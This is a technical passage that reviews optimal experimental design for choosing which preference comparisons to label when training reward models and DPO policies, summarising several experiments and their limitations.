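With fewer labels than features, the information matrix is invertible only because researchers add the small multiple of the identity matrix, λI. When λ is small, a candidate's prediction variance is approximately its squared distance from the span of the vectors already labelled, divided by λ, so the rule picks the comparison that is least like any combination of earlier ones. This is a sensible way to get variety, but with 50 labels and 8,192 features most directions remain unmeasured, and the classical bound of d on the largest variance gives no guarantee about the result.

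### Greedy selection and the two criteria

Most of these methods also skip the calculation of an optimal distribution and choose comparisons one at a time. If M is the current matrix and z the next difference vector,

det(M + zzᵀ) = det M · (1 + zᵀM⁻¹z).

The comparison that raises the determinant most is therefore the one with the largest prediction variance, so the same rule has two names. Zhao and Jun describe APO, the adaptive method of Das and colleagues, as G-optimal, while *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* calls it D-optimal.

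When there are many labels and repeats are allowed, the D-optimal and G-optimal criteria have the same optimal distribution, so the choice between them hardly matters. With few labels, they can select different candidates. Suppose the candidates are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (1.9, 0), M starts as the identity matrix, and we can buy only one label. The first two candidates tie for the largest variance, at 5. Labelling (2, 1) multiplies the determinant by 6 but leaves (2, −1) with a variance of 3.5. Labelling (1.9, 0) multiplies the determinant by only 4.6 but reduces the largest remaining variance to 1.9. A D-optimal rule maximizes the determinant, so it picks one of the first two candidates, while a G-optimal rule minimizes the largest variance, so it picks the third.

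The greedy methods all take the outer point. They use the prediction variance to choose the next label, but they don't choose the label that would most reduce the largest variance. The experiments below test D-optimal or largest-variance selection, so they are evidence about the G criterion only to the extent that those methods agree with it.

Shen and colleagues say they preferred D-optimality because it avoids inverting the information matrix and doesn't require the developer to specify the points at which predictions matter. The second reason is weak when the developer already has a pool of candidates, since the candidates can serve as those points.

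### On-policy training without the design

Kim and colleagues test on-policy DPO but not the preferential design. The abstract of the ICML version lists experiments only with on-policy DPO and reward distillation, which trains a policy to match the reward differences that a reward model assigns. Their results are therefore evidence only about the half of each batch that comes from the current policy.

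The first experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. The starting policy was Pythia-1.4B, and a larger Pythia reward model labelled two summaries of each post. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds with fresh summaries each time, while the off-policy baseline made five passes over the first round's data. Across five runs, the on-policy models kept improving, while the baseline levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

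The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with another reward model as the judge and γ = 0.05. AlpacaEval 2.0 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the tendency of AlpacaEval's judge to prefer longer answers. The table is based on the assumption that the off-policy run reused one batch of labels, as in the first experiment.

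| Training | Batches of labels | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 1 | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

On-policy training finished about four points ahead, but it used three times as many labels. With one batch each, the off-policy model was ahead by 1.4 points, presumably because it had trained on its batch three times. The final comparison holds the amount of training fixed and lets the number of labels vary, which suits a developer with a free AI judge. The theory concerns accuracy for a given number of labels, which neither experiment tests directly. A baseline that drew three batches from π₀ would have separated the benefit of better coverage from that of more data.

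The gain did not come with a loss of other abilities. The two trained models scored within two points of each other on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and each was ahead on three.

The same experiment tested the prediction that resetting the reference policy every round concentrates the model on a single best response. REBEL, a distillation method that resets its reference every round, reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A corrected version, which subtracts the reward the policy has already learned, was still improving after five rounds, when it reached 44.1%. These results are in the predicted direction, but REBEL's drop of 0.9 points is small, and the comparison reports no error margins.

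### D-optimal selection for a reward model

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of selection rules. They tested eight rules on two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses generated by three models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3 8B. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In each round, they drew 500 prompts at random, which gives 22,500 possible pairs of responses. From 20,000 of these pairs, they used the rule to select between 125 and 1,000 for labelling, depending on the experiment.

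Their main rule is D-optimal design with the factor p(1−p), estimated from the current reward model. Finding the best subset of 20,000 pairs exactly is infeasible, so they start from the information matrix for the whole pool and compute how fast the determinant changes with the weight on each pair. That rate is proportional to

p(1−p) · zᵀM⁻¹z,

which is the pair's prediction variance if everything were labelled, multiplied by the information factor. The rule takes the pairs with the largest values or samples in proportion to them. Despite its name, it ranks candidates by much the same quantity that the G criterion tries to keep small.

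Two versions of this rule did best, one that considers only the new batch and one that also counts the information in earlier labels. Both ranked held-out responses more accurately than the other rules, picked better answers from 500 candidates per prompt, and gave more consistent results over the five repeated runs. The other rules included picking the closest pairs, picking the pairs with the largest estimated gap, and maximising the determinant without the factor p(1−p).

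The last of these is the unweighted design that earlier theory recommends when the weights are unknown. Its weaker performance appears to contradict the simulation by Mukherjee and colleagues, in which designs based on estimated weights gained little and sometimes did much worse. The results may differ because Mukherjee and colleagues estimated the weights once and then committed the rest of the budget, whereas Shen and colleagues re-estimated them after every batch, so an early mistake affected only the next few hundred labels.

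Smaller batches also gave better results. This fits the approximation, which scores each pair separately and can therefore put several similar pairs in the same batch. Retraining the reward network on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, so how small the batches can be depends in practice on how quickly people return their answers.

Shen and colleagues then let the rules compare responses to different prompts. This made every rule more efficient, and helped the closest-pair rule most, even though the test still measured rankings within each prompt. The 5,000 responses in a round form about 12 million such pairs, which gives the rules many more kinds of difference to choose from. But the judge in these experiments was an existing reward model, which scores every response on one scale. A person comparing a recipe with an apology may have no such scale, so the gain could be smaller with human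 judges.

Using a reward model as the judge also limits the main result, because the experiment measures how quickly one network can learn to imitate another from chosen comparisons. The two networks may represent text in similar ways, which would make the judge's reward closer to linear in the features than people's reward is. Shen and colleagues suggest that last-layer designs work because embeddings from large models are already close to linear features. They did not train a language model on the resulting rewards, so they did not measure the effect on a policy.

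### D-optimal selection for DPO

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* applies the design to the policy itself, with two methods. ADPO chooses comparisons before their labels are known, and weights each one in the information matrix by how uncertain its outcome is. To save time, it evaluates only a random sample of 256 candidates at each step. ADPO+ chooses from comparisons that are already labelled and uses the labels to improve its choices, which reduces the amount of training but not the amount of labelling.

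The accompanying theorem bounds the largest error in a predicted log-odds by a multiple of d/√n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. When both are 4,096, d/√n is 64. Log-odds of 5 already correspond to a probability of about 99%, so the bound is uninformative at this size.

The first experiments matched the theory's assumptions and used artificial preferences built from two image collections, with 384 features and 65,536 candidate comparisons. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to match the maximum error of random selection with 32,768, at least a fourfold reduction. ADPO, which does not have the labels available to ADPO+, was never worse than random selection or APO on this measure. With enough labels, it also did better on average error and ranking. APO is nearly the same rule without the factor for uncertain outcomes, so this is more evidence that the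 factor helps once there are enough labels to estimate it.

The language-model experiments used Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3 on 5,000 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with two responses. The preference labels came from the dataset's rankings. ADPO+ gave the best fit to the preferences and the widest margin between preferred and rejected responses. ADPO was only among the best three of five methods at larger sample sizes. The methods had no clear order on accuracy, which is how often the trained model favoured the preferred response, and random selection was competitive. The paper's explanation is that many of the response pairs are close in quality, so small changes in the model can reverse their order.

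The set-up also left little room for a difference. Any two selections of 4,096 comparisons from the same 5,000 share at least 3,192. Accuracy is averaged over all 5,000 comparisons, including those used for training. A larger pool would make a stronger test, because a selection rule can only help if it can leave out most of the candidates.

### Largest variance with gradient features

Lin and colleagues combine selection with on-policy sampling. Each round of ActiveDPO has four steps:

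1. Draw 1,000 prompts and generate three responses to each with the current model, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. Compute a projected gradient for every response, and scale it to length one.
3. Choose 50 pairs, each time taking the one with the largest prediction variance and then updating the matrix.
4. Label the pairs and train the model on them with DPO.

Updating the matrix inside the batch prevents the rule from choosing 50 versions of the same comparison. Recomputing the gradients each round, including those of earlier choices, accounts for changing features. This requires a forward and backward pass through the model for every candidate, which Lin and colleagues justify on the grounds that human labels cost much more.

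The scaling in step 2 is necessary because the magnitude of a gradient depends on the length of the response. Without scaling, the rule would partly select on response length. Scaling improved the results on WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, and made little difference for summaries, whose lengths vary less.

The ActiveDPO tests used Reddit summaries and WebGPT questions with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. ActiveDPO generally produced responses with higher average reward than random selection, APO or a rule that favours large estimated reward gaps. The exception was Llama-2 on summaries, where the methods performed about equally by the last round. The reward-gap rule did worse than random selection on Llama-2, and APO's results were inconsistent. Lin and colleagues expect selection to matter less for larger models and for noisy data.

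ActiveDPO generated new responses every round, while APO, following its original description, did not, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of their selection rules. Some of ActiveDPO's lead could come from on-policy sampling, which Kim and colleagues found helpful even without selection. The comparison with random selection is more informative.

Another concern is that the same reward model, trained on human preferences, both supplied the labels and scored the final responses, using 100 prompts for each task. A policy that learned the reward model's mistakes would therefore score well. People might disagree with the scores, particularly if the reward model is least reliable on unusual comparisons, because the rule selects for those.

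A smaller experiment raises doubts about any design that ignores the starting model. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different example answers, then trained each with DPO on the same three preference datasets. The second dataset gave the best win rate for one model and the worst for the other. In the linear theory, a G-optimal design depends on the features of the available responses and not on the starting model π₀, so two models with the same features and response pool would get the same comparisons. Six training runs are weak evidence, but they suggest it is worth computing the features from the model that will be trained.

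### Choosing from more responses

A developer can also generate more responses without collecting more labels. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, do this without an optimal design. They generate up to 128 responses to each prompt and choose two for labelling, using a score that favours pairs that are similar to the other responses but different from each other. Similarity to the other responses is a rough sign of quality, because a response close to many others is unlikely to be a fluke.

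In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. One reward model provided the labels, and two others, Eurus and PairRM, judged the trained models. The table shows win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs. The first four rows use the same number of annotations.

| How responses reach the judge | Eurus | PairRM |
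|---|---|---|
| Two random responses per prompt | 57.1% | 55.5% |
| Two typical responses out of 128 | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| Two typical but different responses out of 128 | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| All 128 responses, for 1 prompt in 64 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All 128 responses, for every prompt | 67.3% | 64.2% |

Choosing typical responses without requiring them to differ did slightly worse than choosing at random. Design theory predicts this, because two typical responses are usually similar. Choosing responses that were both typical and different from each other gave the best result for the budget. This beat random selection by a modest margin, about three points with one judge and between one and two with the other. The margin shrank further when random sampling used a lower-variety setting.

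The fourth row shows that spending the budget on very few prompts worsens results. Labelling everything worked best but required 64 times as many annotations. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, however, fully labelling eight responses for a quarter of the prompts worked well, so the right balance between prompts and responses depends on the task.

These labels had no random noise, because the response with the higher score always won. That removes the main reason for avoiding close pairs. The pool also came entirely from the model being trained, and favoring typical responses would discard most of the rare ones needed for coverage.

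### Designing the generator

The methods so far choose from existing responses. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, instead design the process that generates responses, to learn one person's taste in pictures. The system writes four prompts for an image generator, the user picks the best of the four images, and the choices determine the weights of a linear reward.

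Each prompt consists of six phrases added one at a time. With a vocabulary of 1,000 phrases, there are 10¹⁸ possible prompts, too many to list. Schacht and colleagues instead optimise how often each of four prompt writers uses each phrase at each step, which takes only 4 × 6 × 1,000 = 24,000 numbers. The approximate information matrix depends only on these frequencies, and the design problem stays concave, so Frank-Wolfe can solve it.

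The method uses two approximations. The first treats all four options as equally likely to win, because the user's weights are unknown. The second treats each step as a comparison of single phrases, although the user sees images made from the whole prompt so far. If a prompt's features are the sum of its phrases' features, comparing partial prompts gives at least a quarter of the information calculated for single phrases. But the experiments used features from CLIP, a network that matches text with images, and CLIP's features for a sentence are not the sum of its phrases' features.

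The main experiments used V-optimality, which minimises the average prediction variance over a chosen set of prompts. This is the same kind of criterion as the trace criterion of Han and colleagues, and differs from the G criterion. The only baseline was choosing phrases at random.

GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user and was instructed to prefer one of ten styles, such as futuristic or watercolour. Training used 60 to 300 choices, from 10 to 50 prompt sequences with six choices each. With the design, the learned weights predicted about 60% of new choices at every training size, compared with 25% for guessing among four images. With random exploration, accuracy fell when there was less data. The design therefore helped most when labels were few, which matters because real users have limited patience for labelling.

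The simulated user probably made the task easier, because its taste came from a one-sentence description of a style. CLIP places images close to sentences that describe them, so such a taste should be nearly linear in CLIP's features. A real person might like watercolour landscapes but dislike watercolour portraits, and a single weight on the style could not express that.

In a second version without the fixed vocabulary, four copies of GPT-2 write the prompts. REINFORCE trains them to maximise the determinant of the information matrix, which is the D-optimal criterion. Over 200 training steps, the determinant rose and the four models moved towards four distinct kinds of prompt. A developer can therefore train language models to act as a design without listing what they might write. The coverage problem remains, because REINFORCE learns only from prompts that the current models produce.
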